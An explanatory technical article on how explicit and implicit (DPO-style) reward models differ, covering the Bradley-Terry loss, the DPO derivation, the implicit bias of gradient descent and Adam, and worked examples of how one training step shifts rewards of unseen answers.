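# How the form of a reward model shapes what it learns from preferences

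## What are explicit and implicit reward models?

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reward models as a stand-in for human judgement because people cannot grade every answer produced in training. A better answer should get a higher score. Whether it does depends on the examples the reward model learned from and, less obviously, on the formula that turns the network's internals into a score. The two common formulas give explicit and implicit reward models, respectively.

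Explicit and implicit reward models both learn from comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The judge is often a person and sometimes another language model. For one experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote very simple examples. Each prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. One of the chosen answers is "In my view, the answer is yes", and one of the rejected answers is "My judgement: no". Such an example records which answer the judge chose but not why. The chosen answer agrees with the statement, but it also starts with different words, so either property could explain the choice.

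In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use reward models to label new comparisons, filter training data and choose among a deployed language model's answers. The simplest way to choose is best-of-N sampling, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes as generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Some tasks don't need a learned score because a program can check the result. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) separates training on preferences from the newer training on these verifiable rewards. Learned rewards matter most for style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

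### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It has two parts. The larger part is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and computes a vector of D numbers, the hidden representation h of that sequence. The smaller part is the unembedding matrix U, which has one row of D numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by h gives that token's score as the next token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

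P(next token is v) = exp(U_v · h) / (sum over all tokens w of exp(U_w · h))

The model computes the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For "In my view, the answer is yes", it computes the probability of "In" after the prompt, then of "my" after the prompt and "In", and so on to the end. The result is π(y|x), where π is the language model, y is the answer and x is the prompt. The product of many small numbers is tiny, so in practice people use its logarithm, which is a sum with one term per token.

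### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking by paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge chooses answer y⁺ over answer y⁻ to σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between zero and one. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

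The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this rule gives to the choice the judge actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of this loss over all comparisons. The loss is about 0.69 when the two answers have equal rewards, 0.13 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2.

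The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this affected InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. The team added a constant to the rewards so that their human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. The implicit form is possible because such shifts don't affect the loss.

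### The explicit form

An explicit reward model keeps the network, drops the unembedding matrix and puts a single trainable vector u in its place. The reward is the product of u with the hidden representation of the whole prompt and answer:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Ouyang and colleagues made their reward model this way, starting from a language model trained to imitate human demonstrations and removing its final layer. The vector u has D numbers, one for each entry of h. Training changes u and, usually, the whole network beneath it.

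In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this reward model is a separate network from the language model, and training it is the second of three stages. For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote demonstrations, and the team trained a language model to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the team trained the reward model on the resulting 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The reward model had 6 billion parameters whatever the size of the language model, which went up to 175 billion.

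The last stage includes a brake. A learned reward is only an approximation, and a language model that chases it without limit can end up with answers that score well and read badly. So the training subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers drawn from π. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

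average over answers y from π of r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

with a positive constant β that sets how hard the brake pulls.

### The implicit form and where it comes from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves this maximisation analytically, then rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy. The derivation takes three steps.

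First, find the language model that maximises the quantity above for a given reward r. It is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. The best choice of π is therefore π_opt: the reference model, with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

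Second, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

This looks useless at first, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it.

Third, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss needs r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the difference between two log ratios, each of which a computer can work out exactly. Rafailov and colleagues then replaced the unknown π_opt with a trainable language model π. The implicit reward is

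r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

An answer's reward is positive if the trained model gives it more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives it less. Because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over tokens, the reward is too. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, computes the reward by adding up the difference in log-probability at each token, and notes the practical drawback that scoring needs both the trained model and its reference model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers use each token's term in the sum as the reward for that token.

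The formula can still express all the same preferences without Z(x). For any reward function r, the implicit reward of its π_opt is r(x, y) − β log Z(x). The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the implicit reward ranks all answers to a prompt exactly as r does. Rafailov and colleagues proved this in general. The formula does, however, fix the constant that Ouyang and colleagues had to set by hand. Unlike an explicit reward model, an implicit one cannot raise the reward of every answer to a prompt at once, because the answers' probabilities add up to one.

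An implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model, not how probable the answer is. Suppose β is 1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 1% and the rejected answer 8%. After training, the figures are 2% and 4%. The chosen answer's reward is log 2, about 0.69, and the rejected answer's is about −0.69. The reward model ranks the pair correctly, and the Bradley-Terry rule gives the judge's choice a probability of 80%, but the language model is still twice as likely to produce the rejected answer. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use cases like this one to argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference model does not favour the rejected answers too strongly. Z(x) cancels whether or not this condition is met. The condition concerns whether the optimal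 language model itself favours the answers that people chose.

### Two procedures, and one difference between two scores

Direct preference optimization (DPO) follows from this derivation. It trains the language model on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit reward, and then uses the same model to write answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF first trains a reward model on the preference data and then uses it to train the language model, while DPO trains the language model on the preference data directly. DPO doesn't need to sample answers during training or use a reinforcement learning algorithm, so it resembles ordinary supervised training.

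Comparing DPO with RLHF therefore mixes the effects of the reward's form, the reinforcement learning stage, and the answers that the language model sees in training. For a cleaner comparison, Razin and colleagues set aside answer generation and treat both forms only as scorers. Both reward models start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute the score from the network.

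In an explicit reward model, the tokens of an answer affect the reward only through the final hidden vector. Two answers with nearly the same final vector must get nearly the same reward, whatever words they contain. In an implicit reward model, the score depends on the hidden vector at every position and on the row of the unembedding matrix for the token that comes next, so the identity of each token enters the formula directly. There are other forms too, such as generative reward models, which are language models that judge an answer in text.

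### Accuracy, and the puzzle

The standard test of a reward model uses comparisons that were not in its training data. The model's accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, with a tie counting as half. A reward model that gives every answer the same score therefore has an accuracy of 0.5. An implicit reward model starts training at this accuracy because the trained model and the reference model are initially the same, so every log ratio is zero.

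Perfect accuracy is not a realistic target on human data because labellers often disagree. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two rewards, which matters when a language model trains on them. But it is suitable for comparing the two forms because neither the arbitrary constant for each prompt nor the scale of the scores affects it.

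Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, reported a gap in accuracy on unseen data between explicit and implicit reward models that fit their training data comparably well. The gap is surprising because the two forms share their data, loss and network, and the implicit formula can express any ranking that a reward function can. If both rank the training pairs correctly, the loss doesn't distinguish a good solution from a bad one. Something in how training interacts with the formula must therefore lead the two forms to different solutions.

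Researchers call such steering implicit bias, which means that a training procedure tends to reach some solutions that fit the data rather than others, even though the loss does not favor them. In "implicit reward model", "implicit" instead means that the score comes from the language model's probabilities rather than from an output built for scoring. An explicit reward model has an implicit bias too. This sense of implicit bias is unrelated to the social prejudice that psychologists study under the same name.

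## If many reward functions fit the data, which one does training pick?

Comparisons never determine a reward function completely. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the ambiguity. Part of the ambiguity is the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect how responses to that prompt are ranked.

The more serious freedom is in the rewards for answers that appear in no comparison. A reward function could be a table that assigns 1 to every chosen training answer and 0 to every rejected one. The entries for all other answers could then be any numbers without changing the training loss. A neural network is more constrained than a table because the same weights compute every reward, so adjusting them to correct one answer's reward changes the others too. But a network with more weights than training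 examples usually still has many weight settings that fit the data. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature, one that merely accompanies good answers, can be indistinguishable from a feature that matters.

### One training pair and three perfect fits

A very small case shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, one semantic and one lexical, with a weight for each:

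r = w₁ · semantic + w₂ · lexical

In the single training pair, the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one on the semantic feature and 2 higher on the lexical feature, so its reward is higher by w₁ + 2w₂. This difference is the pair's margin. Any weights that make the margin positive rank the pair correctly, and infinitely many weights make it exactly 1.

If the better answer in a test pair is again ahead by 1 on meaning but behind by 0.4 on wording, its reward lead is w₁ − 0.4w₂. For weights that give a training margin of 1, this lead is positive only if w₂ is below about 0.42.

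One way to choose among the reward functions that fit the data is to pick the one with the smallest weights, but the answer depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a vector.

| Norm | Size of a weight vector | Smallest weights with margin 1 | Reward lead on the test pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | sum of the absolute values | (0, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.04 |
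| L-infinity | largest absolute value | (1/3, 1/3) | +0.2 |

All three solutions fit the training pair perfectly, but one gets the test pair wrong. The L1 solution puts all its weight on the lexical feature because a unit of weight there adds twice as much margin as on the other feature. The L2 solution divides the weight in proportion to the differences in the training pair, and it barely gets the test pair right. The L-infinity norm counts only the larger weight, so the solution with the smallest norm weights both features equally.

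The L1 norm does not inherently favor wording. If the training pair had differed by 2 on meaning and 1 on wording, the L1 solution would have been (0.5, 0), which ignores wording and ranks the test pair correctly by a wide margin. The norm determines how a model divides its reliance among features that all fit, but whether that division works well depends on the data.

### Why gradient descent finds the largest margin

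Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that ordinary gradient descent minimises a norm even when the training objective doesn't call for it. They proved this in the simplest relevant setting, a linear model with fixed features and trainable weights w. For preference data, let zₙ be the features of the chosen answer minus the features of the rejected answer in pair n. The Bradley-Terry loss is then the sum of log(1 + exp(−w · zₙ)) over all pairs, which is logistic regression. An explicit reward model fits this setting if its network stays frozen and only the final vector u trains.

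The theorem assumes that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector w ranks every training pair correctly. Doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best, and the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. But the ranking depends only on the direction of w, not its length. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses this distinction and describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it.

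Soudry and colleagues worked out where the rotation ends. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the vector with the smallest L2 norm among those that give every training pair a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows at most as fast as log log t, so for large t the first term dominates and w points in the direction of ŵ. This is the L2 max-margin solution, because finding the smallest vector with a margin of 1 is the same problem as finding the vector of length 1 with the largest margin. It is also the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that searches for this boundary explicitly. Gradient descent reaches it from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size, although neither the norm nor the margin appears in the loss.

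The reason is the tail of the logistic loss. Once a pair has a large margin m, its contribution to the gradient is roughly exp(−m) times zₙ. A pair with a margin of 1 therefore contributes about 2.7 times as much as a pair with a margin of 2, apart from the sizes of their feature differences. If the weights grow tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. In the long run, nearly all the movement comes from the pairs with the smallest margin, known as support vectors. The initial weights become negligible next to the accumulated updates, so the final direction is a combination of support vectors alone. Their margins also have to even out, since a pair with a smaller margin contributes more to the gradient until its margin matches the others. These are the conditions that define ŵ.

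For a reward model of this kind, the comparisons it fits by the narrowest margin determine the final ranking rule. A mislabelled pair that the model barely fits may therefore influence the rule a great deal, even though thousands of easy pairs may have no influence on it.

Convergence to the max-margin direction is extremely slow. After t training steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, while the distance from that direction has usually shrunk only in proportion to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold and the distance roughly in half. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass over the training data), the training error went from 0.07% to zero and the training loss from 0.002 to 0.00003. The error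 on held-out images fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.77 to 1.18. As the weight vector gets longer, every prediction becomes more confident, including the wrong ones, so the remaining mistakes add more and more to the loss. It is therefore better to judge a model by its held-out errors than by its held-out loss, which means judging a reward model by its held-out accuracy.

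### Changing the optimiser changes the norm

The L2 norm in this theorem comes from gradient descent. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied steepest descent, a family of methods in which each step moves in the direction that lowers the loss most per unit of length, as measured by a norm the user chooses. They proved that on separable data with the same exponential loss, each method approaches the max-margin solution for its own norm.

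With the single training pair (1, 2), the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from zero moves straight along the L2 direction. Steepest descent in the L1 norm is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. Here that is always the lexical weight, so the semantic weight stays at zero. A method that uses only the sign of each gradient entry moves both weights by equal amounts and ends at the L-infinity solution.

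Adam, the optimiser that most deep learning relies on, resembles this last method. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradients. The division cancels the gradient's scale, so in the example both weights receive identical updates although one gradient is twice the other. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam converges to the L-infinity max-margin solution for linear logistic regression. Their proof assumes that step sizes shrink over time and that every step uses the whole training set. It also leaves out the stability constant ε (10⁻⁸ by default), which practical versions add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

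Earlier work by Wang and colleagues showed that when ε, the constant in Adam's denominator, is positive, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent and reaches the L2 solution, because the gradients become so small that ε dominates the denominator. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciled this with the L-infinity result by showing that the two describe different stages of training. For small ε, and under certain conditions on the data and settings, Adam first comes close to the largest L-infinity margin and only much later turns towards the L2 solution. If the step size shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows like the square of log(1/ε). Changing the classifier appreciably takes far longer, a number of steps that grows like a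 power of 1/ε. With the default constant, 1/ε is a hundred million, so the L2 limit is correct but has little practical relevance for a training run of ordinary length.

The solution Adam favours also depends on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that on some datasets, Adam converges to the L2 solution instead when it uses one example per step. In general, this version of Adam maximises a margin under a norm that depends on the data. Developers train language models on small batches, which lie between one example and the whole dataset, and no one has proved that Adam generally prefers the L-infinity margin in that setting.

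### Changing the formula changes it too

The difference in formula between explicit and implicit reward models has a close parallel in the theory of linear networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares several networks with no nonlinear operations. Each can express every linear function of its inputs and nothing else, and they differ only in how their parameters combine to form the function's weights.

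The simplest case is a diagonal network, which writes each weight as a product of separately trained numbers. With two layers, w = a · b for every feature. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that, under some convergence assumptions, gradient descent still leads towards a small L2 norm, but of the trained parameters a and b rather than of w. For a given w, a² + b² is smallest when a and b have equal magnitude, where it equals 2|w|. Summed over all features, this minimum is twice the L1 norm of the weights, so training leads towards weights with a small L1 norm.

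With L layers, the cost of a function is L times the sum of |w|^(2/L) over its weights. As L grows, this sum approaches the number of non-zero weights, so deeper products favour sparser solutions. For more than two layers, the problem has several local solutions, and both Gunasekar and colleagues and *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) established only that training reaches a stationary point, which may not be the best one. Fully connected linear networks with a single output instead keep the L2 solution at any depth. Convolutional linear networks, which apply the same filter at every position, lead to functions with few active frequencies.

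The two-feature example shows how a product produces this effect. Write each weight as w = u² − v², which is a two-layer diagonal network in another guise, and start every u and v at the same value α, so that all rewards begin at zero. The gradient for u is now proportional to u itself, so u grows by percentages instead of by fixed amounts, and v shrinks likewise. The lexical difference is twice the semantic one, which makes the lexical percentages twice as large. If the steps are very small, the weights at any moment are

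w₁ = α² · (K − 1/K) and w₂ = α² · (K² − 1/K²)

where K starts at 1 and increases as training goes on. The ratio of the lexical weight to the semantic one is K + 1/K. It starts at 2, exactly as in plain gradient descent, and then grows without limit towards the L1 solution. The reward model ranks the test pair correctly as long as the ratio stays below 2.5, which means until K reaches 2. At that moment the training margin is 9α².

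In practice, the result therefore depends on α. If α is 0.1, the ranking of the test pair flips when the training margin is only 0.09 and the loss has barely moved from its starting value of 0.69. If α is 1, it flips when the loss has fallen to about 0.0001. If α is 3, the loss would have to fall below 10⁻³⁵, which no real training run reaches. All three runs have the same theoretical limit, which misranks the test pair, but the run with α = 3 would rank it correctly for any practical length of training. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the same transition between L1 and L2 behaviour for diagonal networks in regression, where both the scale and the shape of the starting weights matter.

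Much of this theory assumes infinitely small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extended it to steps of realistic size and to random batches, for any number of layers. They used the squared loss, which has finite solutions, so the starting point has a lasting influence on the result. They found that training approaches the solution of a problem related to minimising a weighted L1 norm. The weights depend on the starting values, plus a correction for the step sizes that disappears as the steps shrink. The preference for sparse solutions therefore doesn't depend on assuming infinitely small steps, though this result still concerns a very simple network.

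### A case that no norm explains

Matrix factorisation was the test case for whether every combination of formula and optimiser has its own norm that training minimises. The model learns a matrix W, written as a product of two or more trainable matrices. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) reported that gradient descent on these factors tends to find matrices with a low nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Such matrices often have low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns account for all their entries. The paper conjectured that with tiny starting values and tiny steps, training converges exactly to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

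*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand. The task is to complete a 2-by-2 matrix whose top-left entry is missing. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, and the bottom-right entry is 0. Any number in the top-left corner fits the data perfectly. The nuclear norm is smallest when that number is 0, and for any norm, the number must lie within some bounded range if the solution is to be nearly minimal.

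Training can instead drive every norm of the matrix to infinity. The determinant of the matrix is the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant keeps its sign throughout training, and under common random starts it is positive half the time. Suppose it is positive and training has brought the two off-diagonal entries close to 1 and the bottom-right entry down to 0.01. The top-left entry must then be above roughly 100, and it goes to infinity as the bottom-right entry approaches 0.

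The rank does become small. A matrix with rows (100, 1) and (1, 0.01), for example, has rank 1 because the first row is 100 times the second. Razin and Cohen proved that the effective rank, a continuous version of rank, falls towards its minimum of 1 while the norms grow without bound. Their theorem assumes infinitely small steps and a particular balance among the starting factors, but in their experiments ordinary gradient descent with small steps behaved the same way. The effect weakens gradually as the bottom-right observation moves away from 0.

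*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) supports a similar view. It gives evidence that, with two factors and an infinitesimally small initialization, training is equivalent to a procedure that searches for a low-rank solution and raises the rank only as needed. It uses this equivalence to construct further counterexamples to the conjecture. Training still favors particular solutions in these cases, but describing them requires following the path of training rather than naming a norm.

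### What changes in a fine-tuned language model

A language model trained as a reward model violates nearly all the assumptions behind the max-margin theorem, most importantly linearity. The theorem assumes fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network, so the hidden representation of every answer changes along with the weights applied to it. The theorem does apply to an explicit reward model with a frozen network, and Razin and colleagues use it for that case in one of their proofs about the two forms.

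Lyu and Li proved a version of the max-margin result for deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *Position* (2026), a paper on the role of ideas in machine learning research, reports that Lyu and Li's experiments on image classifiers also showed margins that kept growing after the training error had reached zero. But the log-probability ratio in an implicit reward model is not homogeneous, because computing it involves a softmax and subtracting a fixed reference term. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that their characterisation does not hold in general without homogeneity. Even where such a theorem holds, it describes a solution with small parameters, and Soudry and colleagues point out that many different functions may be achievable with equally small parameters.

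It is less clear whether preference data are separable. If two labellers disagree about the same pair of answers, no reward function can match both labels, and the loss has a minimum above zero. When the model has only a few features, contradictions between different pairs have the same effect, and the weights may settle at finite values. But most training pairs occur only once, and Bartolomaeus and Rauhut note that large networks can fit even random labels. A big enough reward model can therefore match nearly every training label, including the noisy ones, if it is trained for long enough.

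Training usually stops far short of the max-margin direction, because convergence is logarithmic and the reward model sees each comparison only once or a few times. The starting point therefore still shapes the result, although in a linear model its effect would eventually fade with longer training. For a language model, the starting point is everything it learned from earlier text, including which properties of an answer are already easy to read from its hidden representation.

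So no theorem gives one norm for explicit reward models and another for implicit ones as people train them in practice. But the linear networks show that two formulas can express the same functions, share a loss and an optimiser, and still lead to different rankings of unseen examples. In the two-feature case, this happened because updates in the product form, unlike the plain form, made each weight grow in proportion to its current size. We can do the same calculation for language models by working out how a gradient step on one comparison changes the reward of another answer under each formula.

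## How does one training step change the reward of an unseen answer?

Suppose a reward model takes one gradient step on a single comparison, with prompt x, chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻. The step widens the gap between the rewards of y⁺ and y⁻, and also changes the rewards of other answers. Razin and colleagues worked out the change for any answer y′ to a prompt x′, which can be x or a new prompt.

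They simplified the problem by holding the hidden representations fixed. Training then changes only the final vector u in an explicit reward model, and only the unembedding matrix U in an implicit one. They considered this reasonable because other researchers had built competitive reward models on a frozen network.

For a small step on the Bradley-Terry loss, the change in the unseen answer's reward is approximately

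Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · ∇r(x′, y′) · [∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)]

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇r is the gradient of a reward, a list of how fast the reward changes with each trainable weight. The factor g is σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)), the reward model's current probability for the wrong choice. Since η and g are positive, the sign of the change depends on the gradients, which differ between the two forms.

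### The explicit form compares whole answers

An explicit reward is u · h(x, y), so its gradient with respect to u is simply h(x, y). Putting this into the general rule gives

Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · h(x′, y′) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

This equation is exact for a step of any size, because the reward is linear in u. An unseen answer gains reward if its hidden representation has a larger inner product with the chosen answer's representation than with the rejected answer's. It can gain reward even if it shares no words with the chosen answer.

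A ranking depends on the difference between two rewards, so consider two unseen answers, a and b, to the same prompt. The step changes a's lead over b by

η · g · [h(a) − h(b)] · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

If a agrees with a statement and b disagrees, and the chosen and rejected answers differ in the same way, the two differences may point in similar directions. If they do, the step helps to rank the unseen pair. But the equation doesn't guarantee that the direction represents agreement. If the chosen answer is also longer than the rejected one, and the network encodes length strongly, the same step raises the rewards of long answers.

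The equation also has a drawback when the chosen and rejected answers differ in one small but decisive detail. If their representations are nearly the same, the difference between them is a short vector and u barely moves. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the size of the gradient for u is exactly g times the distance between the two representations. The step changes the pair's own reward gap in proportion to the square of that distance, so if the representations are ten times closer, a step with the same g changes the gap by a hundredth as much.

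Xie and colleagues found that this matters when the whole network trains. They grouped pairs that a reward model misjudged to about the same degree, and within each group the gradients still grew with the distance between the two answers' representations. In the RewardBench benchmark, the reasoning pairs, which might contain a correct program and a copy with one logical error, had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. Giving close pairs more weight in the loss improved reasoning accuracy by over 5% in some of their experiments.

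### The implicit form compares tokens, position by position

The implicit reward takes more steps to analyse because it is a sum over tokens. For a single token v in a context with hidden representation h, the log-probability is U_v · h minus the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum. A gradient step to raise it adds (1 − P(v)) · h to the row of U for v and, because the probabilities must sum to 1, subtracts P(w) · h from the row for every other token w.

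These multipliers form a vector f with one entry per vocabulary token. The entry is 1 − P(v) for the token v that appears and −P(w) for every other token w. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) call f the token force in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*. The gradient for one token is a table of each entry of f multiplied by each entry of h. The inner product of the tables for two tokens in two contexts is therefore (f · f′) × (h · h′), with one factor for the tokens and one for the contexts.

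Adding up all pairs of positions gives the update for the implicit form:

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ η · g · β² · [ Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y⁺) · (h′_k · h⁺_l) − Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y⁻) · (h′_k · h⁻_l) ]

The index k runs over the tokens of the unseen answer and l over the tokens of each training answer. The vector h′_k is the hidden representation just before the unseen answer's k-th token, so it reflects the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens. The vectors h⁺_l and h⁻_l are the corresponding representations for the chosen and rejected answers. The coefficient ρ_kl is the inner product of the two token forces. One factor of β comes from the loss and the other from the reward whose change the equation describes. If the unseen answer has 20 tokens and the two training answers have 30 each, there are 1,200 terms.

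The approximation omits effects proportional to η² and higher powers. Ren and colleagues tested the corresponding formula for ordinary fine-tuning, where each step raises the log-probability of a given token. When they trained only the unembedding matrix, the formula matched the measured changes in log-probability almost perfectly.

### When the coefficient turns negative

Let a be the token in the unseen answer and b the token in the training answer. Let q be the model's next-token probabilities just before a, and p its probabilities just before b. Multiplying out the two token forces gives

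ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − p(a) − q(b) + Σ_v p(v) · q(v)

Each term is easiest to explain when b belongs to the chosen answer and the two contexts have a positive inner product. The step raises the row for b, which directly raises the unseen answer's reward if a is the same token. It also lowers the row for a to the extent that a was likely in the training context, which gives −p(a). Raising b takes probability from a to the extent that b was likely in the unseen context, which gives −q(b). The step also lowers every token in proportion to its probability in the training context. If some of those tokens were also likely in the unseen context, lowering them frees probability for a. The last sum measures this overlap and is always positive.

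If the tokens match, ρ is positive. Razin and colleagues show this by rewriting it as

ρ = (1 − p(a)) · (1 − q(a)) + Σ_{v ≠ a} p(v) · q(v)

in which nothing is negative. If the tokens differ, ρ is negative whenever p(a) + q(b) is larger than the overlap. This happens easily when a and b are interchangeable. If both contexts give "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.5 each, then ρ for that pair is −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Synonyms are likely to compete for the same place in a sentence, so a step that favours one of them can take probability from the other.

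Different tokens can also have a positive coefficient. Suppose both contexts give a third token a probability of 0.9 and give a and b only 0.05 each. The overlap is then about 0.8 and ρ is about 0.7, because raising the probability of b lowers that of the third token, which is also a's main competitor. If the contexts favor entirely different words, all the terms are small and ρ is close to zero. This may be the case for an English and a French answer, since an English context gives "oui" almost no probability and a French one gives "yes" almost none. Training on "yes" would then neither raise nor lower "oui" much through this route.

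The minus sign in front of the second double sum reverses these effects for the rejected answer, so a token that competes with one of its tokens tends to gain. Razin and colleagues conclude that a step may lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one but shares little of its wording, and may raise the reward of an answer that means the same as the rejected one but shares little of its wording.

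### Four possible answers to one prompt

For example, suppose the answers to a prompt are one token long, and a language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "no" 0.2, "certainly" 0.3 and "nope" 0.1. Training then takes one step on a comparison in which "yes" is chosen and "no" is rejected.

In the implicit form, every answer starts from the same context, so all the inner products equal h · h and only the coefficients differ. The overlap is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.3. For example, ρ for "certainly" and "yes" is −0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4. Each implicit change in the table is the coefficient with "yes" minus the coefficient with "no".

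The explicit form uses the representation of the prompt and answer together, which differs from answer to answer. Suppose the representations are (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.9, 0.3) for "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.4) for "nope". The representation of the chosen answer, "yes", minus that of the rejected answer, "no", is (2, 0), so each answer's explicit reward changes by twice the first coordinate of its representation.

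| Answer | ρ with "yes" | ρ with "no" | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| no | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| certainly | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| nope | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.6 |

The implicit changes are in units of η · g · β² · (h · h) and the explicit ones in units of η · g, so their sizes can only be compared within a column. Both forms learn the training pair. In the explicit form, the reward of "certainly" also rises by 3.4 units relative to that of "nope". In the implicit form, the two rewards change by the same amount, so the step does not help rank one answer above the other.

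This happens because the step changes only two rows of the unembedding matrix, raising the score of "yes" by one unit and lowering the score of "no" by one unit. Since "yes" had probability 0.4 and "no" had 0.2, the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum grows by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 units, and the log-probability of every other token falls by that amount. If the two probabilities had been swapped, the log-probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" would both have risen by 0.2. The meaning of the words doesn't affect the result in either case. Razin and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about answers whose tokens never appear in training.

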